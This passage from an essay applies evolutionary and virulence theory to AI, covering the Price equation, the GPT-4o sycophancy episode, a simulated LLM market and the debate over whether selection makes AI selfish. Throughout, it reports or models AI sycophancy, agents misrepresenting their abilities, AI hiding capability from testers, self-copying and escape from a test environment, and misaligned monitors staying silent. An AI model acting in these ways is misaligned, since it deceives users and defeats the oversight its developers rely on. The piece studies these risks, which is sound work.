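All these processes can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, which do not mention the source of variation. Boudry and Friederich therefore ask how Darwinian the evolution of AI is, rather than whether it is Darwinian at all. They use Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian space", which places evolving populations along several dimensions. Populations in one region are textbook cases of natural selection, and those further away are marginal.

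In the textbook case of evolution by natural selection, copying is accurate but imperfect. Most computer viruses are marginal cases because they multiply without any source of variation. AI weights are copied just as exactly, and Boudry and Friederich complain that people who expect AI to evolve have not said whether new variants will come from copying errors or from designers.

The smoothness of the fitness landscape also matters, meaning the extent to which small changes in a trait produce small changes in success. Gradual selection works well on a smooth landscape but gets stuck on a rugged one, because every small step from a modest peak reduces success. Designers can skip the intermediate steps, so an engineer may be able to reach successful designs, harmful or harmless, that mutation never would.

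Godfrey-Smith also considers reproductive specialisation. In most animals, only the germ cells contribute to the next generation, so changes to the rest of the body are not passed on. Slime moulds have no such clear division. Boudry and Friederich do not place AI on this dimension, but it seems to fall between the two. A conversation does not usually change the model's weights, but developers may use people's ratings of the conversation to train the next version.

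A fourth dimension is how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on accident. A chatbot may gain users because it is good, or because its owner installed it on a billion phones. We can infer what selection favours from the successful model's traits only in the first case.

The next dimension is who inherits from whom. In the textbook case, traits pass only from parents to offspring, and the lineages form a tree with separate branches. Boudry and Friederich call inheritance between branches horizontal, which differs from a parasite's horizontal transmission between hosts. Companies borrow from one another so freely that the branches of AI don't stay separate, and Boudry and Friederich think this weakens natural selection. This is a problem for virulence theory because a strain's level of harm may come from several unrelated ancestors, so we can infer less about its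 descendants from its past success.

Boudry and Friederich give most weight to direction by intelligent agents. This can affect both variation and selection, since engineers choose which changes to try and people choose which results to keep. They consider the direction of selection more consequential, and it leads them to compare AI with domesticated animals. They are responding to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued that we should expect AI to become selfish by default. They conclude that AI is too far from the textbook case of natural selection to justify that expectation.

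That conclusion is about selfishness and does not mean that AI will do little harm. Boudry and Friederich point out that an army could breed lethal systems while controlling every step of their reproduction. The framework shows how much of the explanation must come from something other than blind selection, but it gives no way to calculate the result.

### Separating selection from design

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, does allow such a calculation. It divides the change in the average value of any trait into two parts:

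Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

z is an individual's score on the trait, and z̄ is the population average. The individual's relative growth, w, is its growth divided by the average, so a model with w = 1.1 grows 10% faster than average. Δz is the difference between an individual's score and that of its successors. Cov is covariance, which is positive if high scorers tend to grow faster, and E is an average over the population. *Qualia & Natural Selection* (2025) calls the first term selection and the second transmission. Transmission here means passing traits from parent to offspring, not infection.

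Take two chatbots with equal shares of the market. One scores 0.2 for flattery and the other 0.6, so the average is 0.4. Users like flattery, and the relative growth of the two models is 0.9 and 1.1. The selection term is the average of each model's deviation in growth multiplied by its deviation in flattery:

½ × (−0.1)(−0.2) + ½ × (0.1)(0.2) = 0.02

If the successors are exact copies, this is the only change. The developers could instead retrain each successor to be either less or more flattering by 0.15.

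| Retraining | Successors' scores | Selection | Transmission | Total change | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 and 0.60 | +0.02 | 0 | +0.02 | 0.42 |
| Down by 0.15 | 0.05 and 0.45 | +0.02 | −0.15 | −0.13 | 0.27 |
| Up by 0.15 | 0.35 and 0.75 | +0.02 | +0.15 | +0.17 | 0.57 |

Selection favours flattery equally in all three cases, but the developers' aim determines whether flattery rises or falls. Selection would outweigh retraining against flattery only if that retraining lowered flattery by less than 0.02 per generation.

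Design is also faster than selection here. If the same growth advantage continued for ten generations with no retraining, the average would reach 0.55, still below the 0.57 that one upward retraining achieves. Retraining can also raise the average past 0.6, the score of the more flattering model, which selection could never do without new variants.

The trade-off model is in effect a theory of the selection term. It assumes that mutation is as likely to make a strain slightly milder as slightly harsher, so the other term is close to zero. This assumption is reasonable for a virus, but for AI it holds only if developers aim at neither the harmful trait nor anything correlated with it.

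However, the equation only accounts for changes, and it holds whatever caused them. If developers retrained their models to flatter because they had seen flattering models gain users, the equation would record the change as transmission, even though competition caused it. So a large transmission term does not show that developers are free of market pressure, which acts through their decisions as well as through the growth of rival models.

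### Does design prevent harm?

Even if designers can outweigh selection, the systems they design may not be safe. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) gives one version of the argument that they will be. Living things have to maintain themselves or die, and natural selection has given them drives that serve survival, growth and reproduction. Language models produce outputs for people and take their goals from users' prompts. Heylighen concludes that the models have no motive of their own to dominate people or compete with them for resources.

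This may well be right about motives, but virulence theory doesn't depend on them, since a virus can kill its host without having any drives. The theory concerns whether a harmful variant spreads, and for AI systems the equivalent question is whether someone builds one. Heylighen also accepts that designers can cause harm by choosing a poor measure of what they want. For instance, a school that rewards teachers for exam results may get drilling instead of understanding.

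Lo and Zhao work out what happens when a fast process of improvement uses the wrong measure. In their model, members of a lineage choose between two actions, and the best proportion for each action depends on the environment, which has just changed. They measure how much growth a population loses because its behaviour no longer fits the environment, and compare three ways of recovering.

Under Darwinian evolution, each member's behaviour stays fixed, and the population recovers only through the reproduction of members that already behave correctly. Under Lamarckian evolution, every generation also learns, closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap to the target and passes on the improvement. Agent-directed evolution adds a search in which the system generates n variants of itself and an evaluator picks the one closest to the target. Learning then continues from that variant.

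Suppose the best proportion shifts from 50:50 to 80:20. Lo and Zhao's formulas imply that Darwinian selection eventually cuts the lost growth by about a third per generation, while learning that closes half the gap cuts the loss by three quarters. If the system also tries four variants each time, on a problem where one variant can close almost the whole gap, the loss falls by more than 99%. Selection is also slow when the right behaviour is rare at first. If only one member in a million is well adapted, selection needs roughly 70 generations to make that type common, whereas learning and search do not have to wait for it to spread.

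The system adapts just as fast when the evaluator's target is wrong. It moves towards the wrong behaviour, and gets there sooner with more variants, while its measured performance keeps improving. Blind selection can eventually correct this, though perhaps slowly, because it acts on real results and so can favour systems that behave correctly. But it corrects only mistakes that reduce growth, so it would miss harm that does not drive users away.

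### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that its responses were geared towards pleasing users at the expense of honesty or the users' interests. OpenAI reported that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

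The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. The assessment did not isolate the effect of any single change. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

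Nobody intended this result, but the process behind it was far from blind. The results of OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, although none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

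In Price equation terms, most of the change was transmission. OpenAI replaced one version with another, and within two days the change had reached a service that 500 million people used each week, without a flattering model having to win customers from an honest one over many generations. The trial beforehand was a form of selection, because OpenAI would probably have held the update back if users had disliked it. But the trial relied on ratings, preferences between answers, and usage, which are close to what the new reward signal measured, so both the design and the trial favoured approval. *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, as saying that it is risky to train on thumbs-up data at all.

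OpenAI was also able to end the episode quickly. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. A biologist cannot recall a virulent strain and replace it with an earlier one. The case shows that a design change can cause harm quickly but can also be reversed quickly, if someone notices the harm and is willing to act.

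The episode is less informative about virulence, because OpenAI published no measure of how much harm the update did, and flattery is at most a rough proxy for harm. The update also cannot have started the spiral personas, which were already spreading with GPT-4o at the start of April.

Developers who do measure sycophancy have reduced it unevenly. In May 2026 the programmer Simon Willison quoted figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on conversations where people sought personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The average can therefore be low even when the rate is high in the kind of conversation where spiral personas appeared.

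Harris's model points to a further risk if people keep choosing systems by judgement. If a system's reproductive success is the sum of its real usefulness and its ability to deceive evaluators, selection will increase both. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria instead, such as performance on a well-defined task.

### A market that nobody aimed at wrong answers

An objective criterion can fail too. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a small economy in which language models earned money by doing arithmetic. Each run lasted 25 rounds and had 20 agents, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their system prompts. In each round, every agent received the same problem, such as the difference between two products of five-digit numbers.

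Every agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, an agent paid 500 for a wrong answer and nothing for the length of its working. In the other, it paid nothing for wrong answers but one unit for each token, the small chunk of text in which models write. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors and asked the same Claude model to rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation".

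The language model that wrote the new prompts had no information about what the market rewarded. The agents had no such information either, and they had no memory and got no feedback. The variation was therefore undirected in the biologist's sense, even though a language model can write with a purpose. A third condition had no payments. In each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of others, also chosen at random.

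These are the averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy collapsed although nothing rewarded wrong answers. Agents that showed more of their working were more often right, with a correlation of 0.82 between tokens and accuracy across all 1,751 agents, so selection against length also selected against accuracy. By the end, prompts in this market contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

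The condition without selection, which gives an idea of the transmission term, saw accuracy rise by 29 percentage points, perhaps because Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. With only ten runs, this could be chance. If the rise was real, selection in the token market overcame a drift in the opposite direction within 25 rounds. The earlier example, in which retraining easily outweighed selection, is therefore not a general rule. In the token market, bankruptcy was a strong form of selection, and nobody was correcting the prompts.

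Both markets may still have been evolving when the experiment ended. An agent that pays for tokens breaks even at 100 tokens per answer, so the average agent in the last round was still losing 60 units per answer. The experiment gives no estimate of where accuracy would have settled.

As in the trade-off model, the damage was a side effect, in this case of brevity. But Pilgrim and colleagues chose two traits they already knew to be linked, and they used a single model and a simple task. Their imaginary customers also paid in full for wrong answers. The researchers expect agents this bad to do worse where somebody checks the work, and they have not yet tested a market that charges for both errors and tokens. The experiment does show that an objective criterion, such as a token count, can still select for something nobody wants. Harris's remedy would therefore need a criterion that measures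 the right thing as well as being objective.

### Systems that plan

A system with foresight poses a separate problem for the analogy, because it can change its behavior while its weights and prompt stay the same. Some parasites also adjust to circumstances, as phage lambda does when it switches between bursting cells and lying dormant. But the phage inherits a switching rule that past selection shaped, whereas a system that plans could work out a response to a situation none of its predecessors faced.

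A reader of *Persona Parasitology* argued that a capable reasoner can choose parasitism, predation or cooperation depending on which serves its goals, and called this economic rather than evolutionary parasitism. A system that plans might have no fixed level of harm for selection to act on. It could treat users well while it needed their approval and exploit them afterwards, or it could give up a useful form of exploitation because it foresaw that people would shut it down. Its behavior under selection would therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave later.

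Pilgrim and colleagues describe two experiments that suggest this already matters. Ying and colleagues (2026) let agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so, even though there was no selection between agents. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a game in which they could donate to one another, kept the more successful half in each generation, and had newcomers form strategies with advice from the survivors. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. The selection rule was the same each time, so the differences presumably came from how the models reasoned about the game. But every condition included selection, so the experiment cannot show how much selection contributed.

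Boudry and Friederich discuss the most worrying case, an AI that works out what its breeders are looking for and hides its selfishness. They reply that such an AI must already be selfish, so the scenario cannot explain how selfishness evolves. For deception to evolve by Darwinian selection, it would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. This is a fair answer to the claim that selection produces selfish AI, but a weaker defence against deception in general, since a system with an ordinary goal might hide its plans simply to avoid being replaced before it reaches that goal. Boudry and Friederich set that argument aside as a separate one, and Heylighen rejects it. The argument concerns planning, and virulence theory has little to contribute to it.

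Douglas accepts that AI systems can do something like reasoning and lists this among the points where the parasite analogy may fail. Replying to a reader who thought it invalidated most of the essay's predictions, Douglas tentatively argued that selection would still produce much of the adaptation. A single AI can reason through only a small share of the possible variants, and it gets poor feedback on which ones succeed. Many users and chatbots trying variants more or less at random can test far more of them, even if none understands why one version spreads.

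*Optimisation selective versus predictive* (2026), also by Douglas, generalises the distinction. A selective process achieves a result by keeping what works, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic. A predictive process achieves one by working out in advance what will succeed, as when a hacker finds a way into a secure system. Many cases are mixtures, such as dog breeding, where breeders foresee roughly what they want but rely on inheritance to produce it. Douglas warns that people too readily see intention in the products of selection, and then expect them to behave consistently in new situations or underestimate them because no planning is visible.

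Douglas counts some kinds of training as selective, and readers disagreed. One objected that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, has no population of candidates and rejects none. Another answered that gradient descent can be seen as choosing, with almost no foresight, among all the small steps available at each moment. The objection seems right about the mechanism, since gradient descent calculates a direction instead of trying variants. But the reply explains why training produces surprises like those of selection. Each step is calculated from the score alone, and nobody has to understand what else will change along with the score. For example, the planners of the GPT-4o update could predict that ratings would rise, but they failed to predict what would raise them.

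Selection has an advantage over planning when people are trying to stop a pattern from spreading. A filter that catches AI systems with malicious plans favors patterns whose personas sincerely mean well and happen to spread anyway, without any system having to devise this as a strategy. *Persona Parasitology* proposes looking back at such cases to see whether evasion resulted from careful reasoning or from selection. A long series of variants that the filter caught, followed by one that got through, would point to selection. A first attempt that already fit the gaps in the filter would be better explained by planning.

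## Humans as breeders

People decide which AI models to release, improve and retire, so they are breeders as well as hosts. An influenza patient has no such say in which strain of the virus multiplies. Breeding turned wolves into lapdogs, and Boudry and Friederich think it is making AI docile in much the same way. If they are right, a theory about parasites that nobody bred may be a poor guide to AI.

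### Domestic, feral and wild

*The Selfish Machine* defines domestication by control of reproduction, the most common biological criterion. A population is domesticated if people decide which of its members breed. If the animals escape and choose their own mates again, they have gone feral. Wild animals were never under human control. There are many intermediate cases, such as house cats, most of which choose their own mates.

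AI is thoroughly domesticated in the sense that people decide which systems are built and released. OpenAI decided to build GPT-5 as a successor to GPT-4, and then to release it. GPT-5 did not arise from competition among slightly different copies that GPT-4 made of itself. Some developers use evolutionary search to improve their systems, but people still choose which results to keep.

There is also no wild AI, though AI could become feral. One of Boudry's readers pointed out that the difference between wild and feral matters because feral animals inherit the traits breeders selected in their ancestors. Feral dogs may be more aggressive than pets, but they still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. Feral AI would likewise start with the traits its developers gave it, though selection could change them later.

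Some biologists reject human control as the criterion for domestication. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) note that 76% to 83% of dogs live outside direct human control. They call a population domestic if it cannot sustain itself outside an environment that people have created, and feral only once it has evolved to live without one, as the ancestors of dingoes did. By this definition, even an unwanted species such as the bed bug is probably domestic.

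The two definitions would classify an escaped AI differently. A system that copied itself from one rented server to another without permission would be feral by Boudry and Friederich's criterion but domestic by that of Lord and colleagues, because it would still need data centres. People who supply a habitat have some power over what lives there, but they are breeders only if they influence which variants get copied.

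### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning they will have no motivation to cooperate with humans.

The first premise requires Lewontin's three conditions. AI systems differ, and people adopt some more widely than others. For the third condition, heredity, *Introduction to ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2024) lists copying, modification such as fine-tuning, and imitation of one AI by another.

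This shows only that selection occurs. Hendrycks argues that it could dominate because companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI, and spend less time checking them, will beat more cautious rivals. This competition may prevent developers from shaping their systems as carefully as they would like. If AI systems later take over building their successors, human intentions will matter even less, and many generations could pass within minutes.

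Hendrycks illustrates the second premise with a story in which one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options and some extra ones, so it will generally perform better, and its type will spread. The same reasoning applies to agents that deceive people, gather power or avoid being switched off. Hendrycks accepts that evolution sometimes produces cooperation, as in ants, but argues that the conditions for it are missing in AI development. A few developers who build altruistic systems cannot prevent this outcome, because less altruistic systems will outcompete theirs.

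"Selfish" has a broad meaning in this argument. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies the word to AIs that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors, because this reduces human control. An AI could do that without a selfish motive. A reader of *AI and Evolution*, a forum post about Hendrycks's paper, made a related objection. Parents who care for a child have altruistic motives, but their care is selfish in evolutionary terms because it spreads their genes. Selection for whatever spreads therefore does not show that AI systems will lack concern for people. The objection weakens Hendrycks's conclusion about motives but not the warning about harm.

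### Boudry and Friederich's answer

Boudry and Friederich argue that "natural selection" changes its meaning between the two premises. In the first, it covers any process that meets Lewontin's conditions, including dog breeding. The evidence for the second comes from creatures such as lions and viruses, which evolved with nobody choosing among them. Selfishness is common under blind selection, but that does not mean breeding will produce it.

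Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection in an appendix because he considers it of little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that selection takes place either way, but they think the distinction strongly affects which traits result. People often killed dogs that attacked them, or at least did not breed from them, so meeker dogs tended to leave more descendants. Other breeders wanted fighting dogs and produced them. Boudry and Friederich expect AI developers to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking, which would put such systems at a disadvantage.

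This answers the second premise better than the first. Someone who refuses to breed from a vicious dog usually loses little, but a company that holds back a profitable model may lose its customers to a rival. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition made aviation safer. Airlines compete on their safety records, and accidents can ruin them. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although its critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

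These examples show that competition need not make a technology more dangerous. But a plane crash is sudden and public, and investigators can usually trace it to a cause. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and its engineers understand it poorly. They see no reason why either difficulty would create selection for selfishness. That is fair, but breeders cannot select against a fault they don't notice. If the fault brings in business, as weak constraints do in Hendrycks's story, it can spread without any breeder wanting it.

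### The exchange in PNAS

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (*PNAS*, 20 April 2026), defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and nobody sets the criteria.

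Müller and colleagues give Tierra as one example of an ecosystem. It is a digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Tierra produced parasites, and then parasites of those parasites, without anyone selecting for them. It ran in a closed environment, but Müller and colleagues think some current methods are edging towards open evolution, and they cite the self-rewriting agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

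Müller and colleagues also argue that an evolving AI could be dangerous without being very intelligent. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more complex than itself. Any efficient self-copying system would also eventually divert resources that people need. Müller and colleagues therefore want humans to keep "absolute and complete" central control over AI reproduction.

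Boudry replied in essays, including *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), and then in a letter to *PNAS*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thought Müller and colleagues had overstated how close it was. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent's chance of having successors depends mainly on its scores on coding tests that people chose. Its designers are therefore still breeders, even though they do not write the new code.

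*PNAS* published the letter in July 2026 with a reply from Müller and colleagues. They appealed to the precautionary principle, arguing that when some experts think society could collapse, policy should address the worst case. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledged that evolution did not produce these abilities, but said the abilities make a move to the ecosystem scenario possible.

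In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answered that the precautionary principle ignores what people lose by going without a technology. For instance, several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine for fear of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more of them. He nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-copying agents. So both sides want to keep AI domesticated, but they disagree about how much protection that gives.

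### Does breeding for intelligence weaken control?

Müller and colleagues object to the comparison with farm animals mainly because people select for different traits in AI systems. A sheep with better wool or a cow with more milk is no harder to keep in a field. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people can control other species because their own cognitive ability is superior. On this view, each successful round of breeding narrows the cognitive gap that the breeder's control depends on.

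Boudry replies that people have for decades selected chess programs for better play. The programs now easily beat every human player and are no harder to control than before. He argues that greater ability does not produce a desire to dominate. Somebody would have to program that desire, or thousands of generations of blind selection would have to produce it.

Boudry is right that ability differs from desire, but control depends on both. A farmer relies on sheep being docile and on their being unable to open the gate. Improving a chess program doesn't help it escape control, because chess involves no knowledge of computers or people. But general-purpose models improve at programming and at finding security flaws, the skills a system would need to get around its restrictions. A reader of *What Does AI Want?* raised the case of an agent system running on OpenAI models that broke out of an isolated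 test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that selecting for useful skills can produce the ability to escape, though it doesn't show that the models wanted power.

The Price equation helps to separate the two positions. Selection for ability changes controllability only if the two vary together among the available models. In the simulated market described earlier, selection for short answers also reduced accuracy, because longer answers tended to be more accurate. Müller and colleagues expect a similar link between greater ability and weaker control. Developers can counteract it by selecting for obedience or training it directly, so the result depends on which effect is faster. The examples of chess programs and sheep provide little evidence about that.

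### Are many independent selectors still breeders?

Müller and colleagues argue that models with openly published weights have no single breeder with a plan. Users, hobbyists and competing companies can all copy and modify them, and nobody controls the whole process. In their view, this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select a model for docility, and a platform may then select its descendants for holding attention or evading filters.

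Boudry answers that domestication has usually worked this way. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from separate decisions by thousands of people, many of whom had no long-term aim. He adds that varied tastes should make it less likely that one type of AI, such as a power-hungry one, will take over everywhere. He compares a platform that wants an addictive chatbot to a tobacco company. It may do harm, but he attributes that harm to people's pursuit of profit, which he thinks talk of "selfish" AI obscures.

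Archaeologists broadly support Boudry's history. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, describe a shift from seeing domestication as rapid and deliberate to seeing it as slow, largely unconscious and spread over many lineages. But this history makes domestication less reassuring. If early farmers did not plan the results, the usefulness of modern crops is weak evidence that breeders get what they want. Lord and colleagues cite an analysis of large cereal grains, which seem to have evolved because seedlings competed with one another in the conditions that farming created, rather than through selection for yield.

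The argument from varied tastes works only if selectors want different things, as people who kept sheepdogs and lapdogs did. If thousands of platforms each want their users to stay longer, they will select in the same direction without coordinating. For virulence theory, it matters little whether we call these platforms breeders. The important question is whether they are less likely to copy a system if it harms their users.

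Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a separate letter to *PNAS*, argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They would examine five properties of an AI system together with the software around it:

- whether it can start new copies or instances of itself
- whether prompts, memories, code or other features persist from one version to the next
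- whether anything alters those features, such as fine-tuning or self-modification
- whether rewards, market success or the evasion of controls favour some variants
- whether it can reach outside resources such as browsers or cloud computers

Rana and Singh would also require developers of powerful agents to keep records of descent and to be able to revoke any variant. These records would help identify strains, though only for systems whose developers cooperate.

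### Judging systems by outward behaviour

Müller and colleagues also argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their "phenotype", meaning their visible behavior, because nobody will understand their inner workings well enough. Boudry accepts this but sees nothing new in it, since people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was.

Those breeders did run into trouble, however. *The Selfish Machine* itself mentions potato varieties that became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. Müller and colleagues worry mainly about rare but catastrophic failures, and simple statistics supports their concern. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about three times in 10,000. At that rate, it would fail about 300,000 times in a billion uses. A software company may also distribute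 the same fault to all its customers at once, whereas a breeder finds faults in one litter at a time.

The tests also have to resemble real use. An AI system might behave well in a test because it has worked out what the testers want, which a dog at a show does not do. Mohseni models a case in which people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If such an AI expects to lose less by hiding its ability than it would gain by not being halted, every highly capable AI hides it, including the well-intentioned ones. Testing then fails to reveal capability, and concealment is not evidence of bad intentions.

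Boudry doubts that present models deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth benefits from misleading wing patterns because its genes leave more copies. In Boudry's view, a deployed language model has nothing comparable to gain, and what looks like deception is an imitation of deceptive people in its training data. This is in tension with his earlier argument that deception lowers a model's fitness because companies retrain models that they catch deceiving. If getting caught makes a trait less likely to survive into the next version, undetected deception has an advantage over detected deception. This feedback may be weak, but it works whether or not the model has any interests.

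He also cites the observation that newer models score better on tests of alignment, the match between a system's behaviour and what people intend. This is evidence that breeding works on the traits the tests measure. We cannot infer from it how much of the improvement would hold in situations the tests do not cover.

### Plants that select their bacteria

Like people, some other hosts influence which of their symbionts reproduce. Peas, beans and other legumes house soil bacteria called rhizobia in small root swellings (nodules). The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them. Converting nitrogen uses energy, so a strain that took the food and gave nothing back should be able to grow faster. A plant usually carries several strains at once, so we would expect competition within the plant to let freeloading strains take over.

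In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues tested whether legumes prevent this by penalising unhelpful bacteria. They took a normally helpful strain and stopped it from supplying nitrogen by replacing the nitrogen around the roots with argon, which the bacteria cannot use. They used a single strain because a good strain and a bad one might differ in other ways. The plants penalised the bacteria that stopped helping, and these bacteria reproduced less. Biologists call such penalties sanctions.

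Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025), in *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, replaced nitrogen with argon in the same way, using a relative of alfalfa. They also tested mutant bacteria that could not fix nitrogen, and fertiliser that made the bacteria's help unnecessary. The plants responded to freeloaders by shutting down functions that support the partnership and activating their defences.

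The review *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* distinguishes partner selection, in which a plant favours certain strains when nodules first form, from sanctions, which follow. AI developers do something similar at both stages, since they can refuse to release a model and can retrain or withdraw it later.

Sanctions have weaknesses that are relevant to AI. Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?*, point out that sanctions may have to respond to very small differences in how helpful strains are. Otherwise a slightly less helpful strain can gain an advantage by keeping a little more for itself, and a strain slightly worse still can then replace it.

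Another weakness is that a plant may punish the wrong unit. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, found that peas sanction whole nodules rather than single cells, so a poor strain could shelter in the same nodule as a good one. *Applying Reversible Mutations of Nodulation and Nitrogen-Fixation Genes to Study Social Cheating* describes an experiment with beans in which about 40% of nodules held both normal bacteria and mutants with impaired nitrogen fixation, and the mutants had the advantage inside those nodules.

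A developer faces a similar difficulty because it usually keeps or retires a model as a whole. It may keep a model that gives excellent help with programming even if the model reinforces the delusions of a small number of users. Freeloaders might survive in a nodule for the same reason, because they share it with a productive strain.

So virulence theory already allows for hosts that select. Human breeding is an extreme version of this. A legume uses evolved mechanisms to respond to bacteria that arrive from the soil, whereas a developer can decide which variants will exist, test them before anyone uses them, and recall every copy it runs. But both can select against harm only if they detect it and penalize it enough.

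### How much detection is enough?

Mohseni gives an exact condition. Suppose that AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves a share x of its resources to humans and keeps 1 − x. A misaligned variant leaves nothing. Monitors detect it with probability q, and when they do, they remove a fraction σ of what it holds. On average, it keeps 1 − σq. The misaligned variant therefore spreads when 1 − σq is greater than 1 − x, or more simply when

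σq < x

Misaligned variants spread if the chance of detection times the penalty is less than the share that aligned variants leave to humans. With a penalty of 0.5 and a share of 0.2, they spread if the chance of detection is below 0.4.

| Chance of detection | Expected loss to sanctions | Misaligned variant keeps | Aligned variant keeps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Misaligned variants spread |
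| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Neither has an advantage |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Misaligned variants die out |

With detection at 0.3, the misaligned variant's advantage is only about 6% per generation. If it started as 1% of the population, it would need roughly 76 generations to reach half. That would take about 38 years for a company that releases two models a year, but perhaps only three days for agents that copy themselves every hour.

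The condition also implies that generous systems are harder to protect. If aligned variants left half of their resources to humans, a penalty of 0.5 would only just offset the advantage of misaligned variants, even if monitors caught every one. With a total penalty, such as deleting the variant, monitors would only need to catch a share greater than x.

Small departures from alignment pose the difficulty that Oono and colleagues describe. If a variant left humans 15% of its resources instead of 20%, monitors would, by the same arithmetic, have to catch it only about 12% of the time to stop it. But a system that gives slightly less is presumably much harder to recognise than one that gives nothing, and if it spreads, people judge the next variant against it.

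The situation is less stable if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population. Mohseni assumes that misaligned monitors report nothing, so detection falls as their share, z, grows. If q₀ is the chance of detection when every monitor is aligned, the actual chance is q₀(1 − z), and protection fails once z passes

1 − x/(σq₀)

With q₀ at 0.8 and the same penalty and share as before, the threshold is 1 − 0.2/0.4, or half the population. When 40% of the population is misaligned, detection is 0.48 and misaligned variants still decline. At 60%, detection is 0.32 and they take over. The system can therefore recover only while misaligned variants are a minority. Mohseni recommends taking monitors from outside the population they watch.

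Mohseni counts developers' choices among the sanctions, so the result covers breeding as well as policing. The assumption about growth fits breeding less well, because companies decide how many copies of today's AI systems to run, and the systems do not multiply by hoarding resources. Mohseni's model would apply more directly if companies ran more copies of the systems that earned the most, since a system that gave its users less might then earn more money for copies. Nobody has measured any of the three quantities for real systems. The condition is most useful as a reminder that a good chance of detection achieves little when the penalty is small.

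### When breeding overrides virulence theory

The trade-off model can include breeders if we add a term to it. Let s(α) be the rate at which people end infections because they have noticed the harm, α. Then

R0 = β(α) / (m + α + s(α))

In the earlier example, with β = √α and m = 0.04, the most successful strain had a virulence of 0.04. If people also end infections at a rate of three times the virulence, so that s(α) = 3α, the optimum falls to 0.01. This kind of breeding leaves the trade-off in place but ends infections with more harmful strains sooner, so selection favours milder strains.

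Culling without regard to harm instead raises m, and with it the optimal virulence. A company that replaces its models on a fixed schedule, without checking what they do to users, might therefore favour patterns that exploit users quickly.

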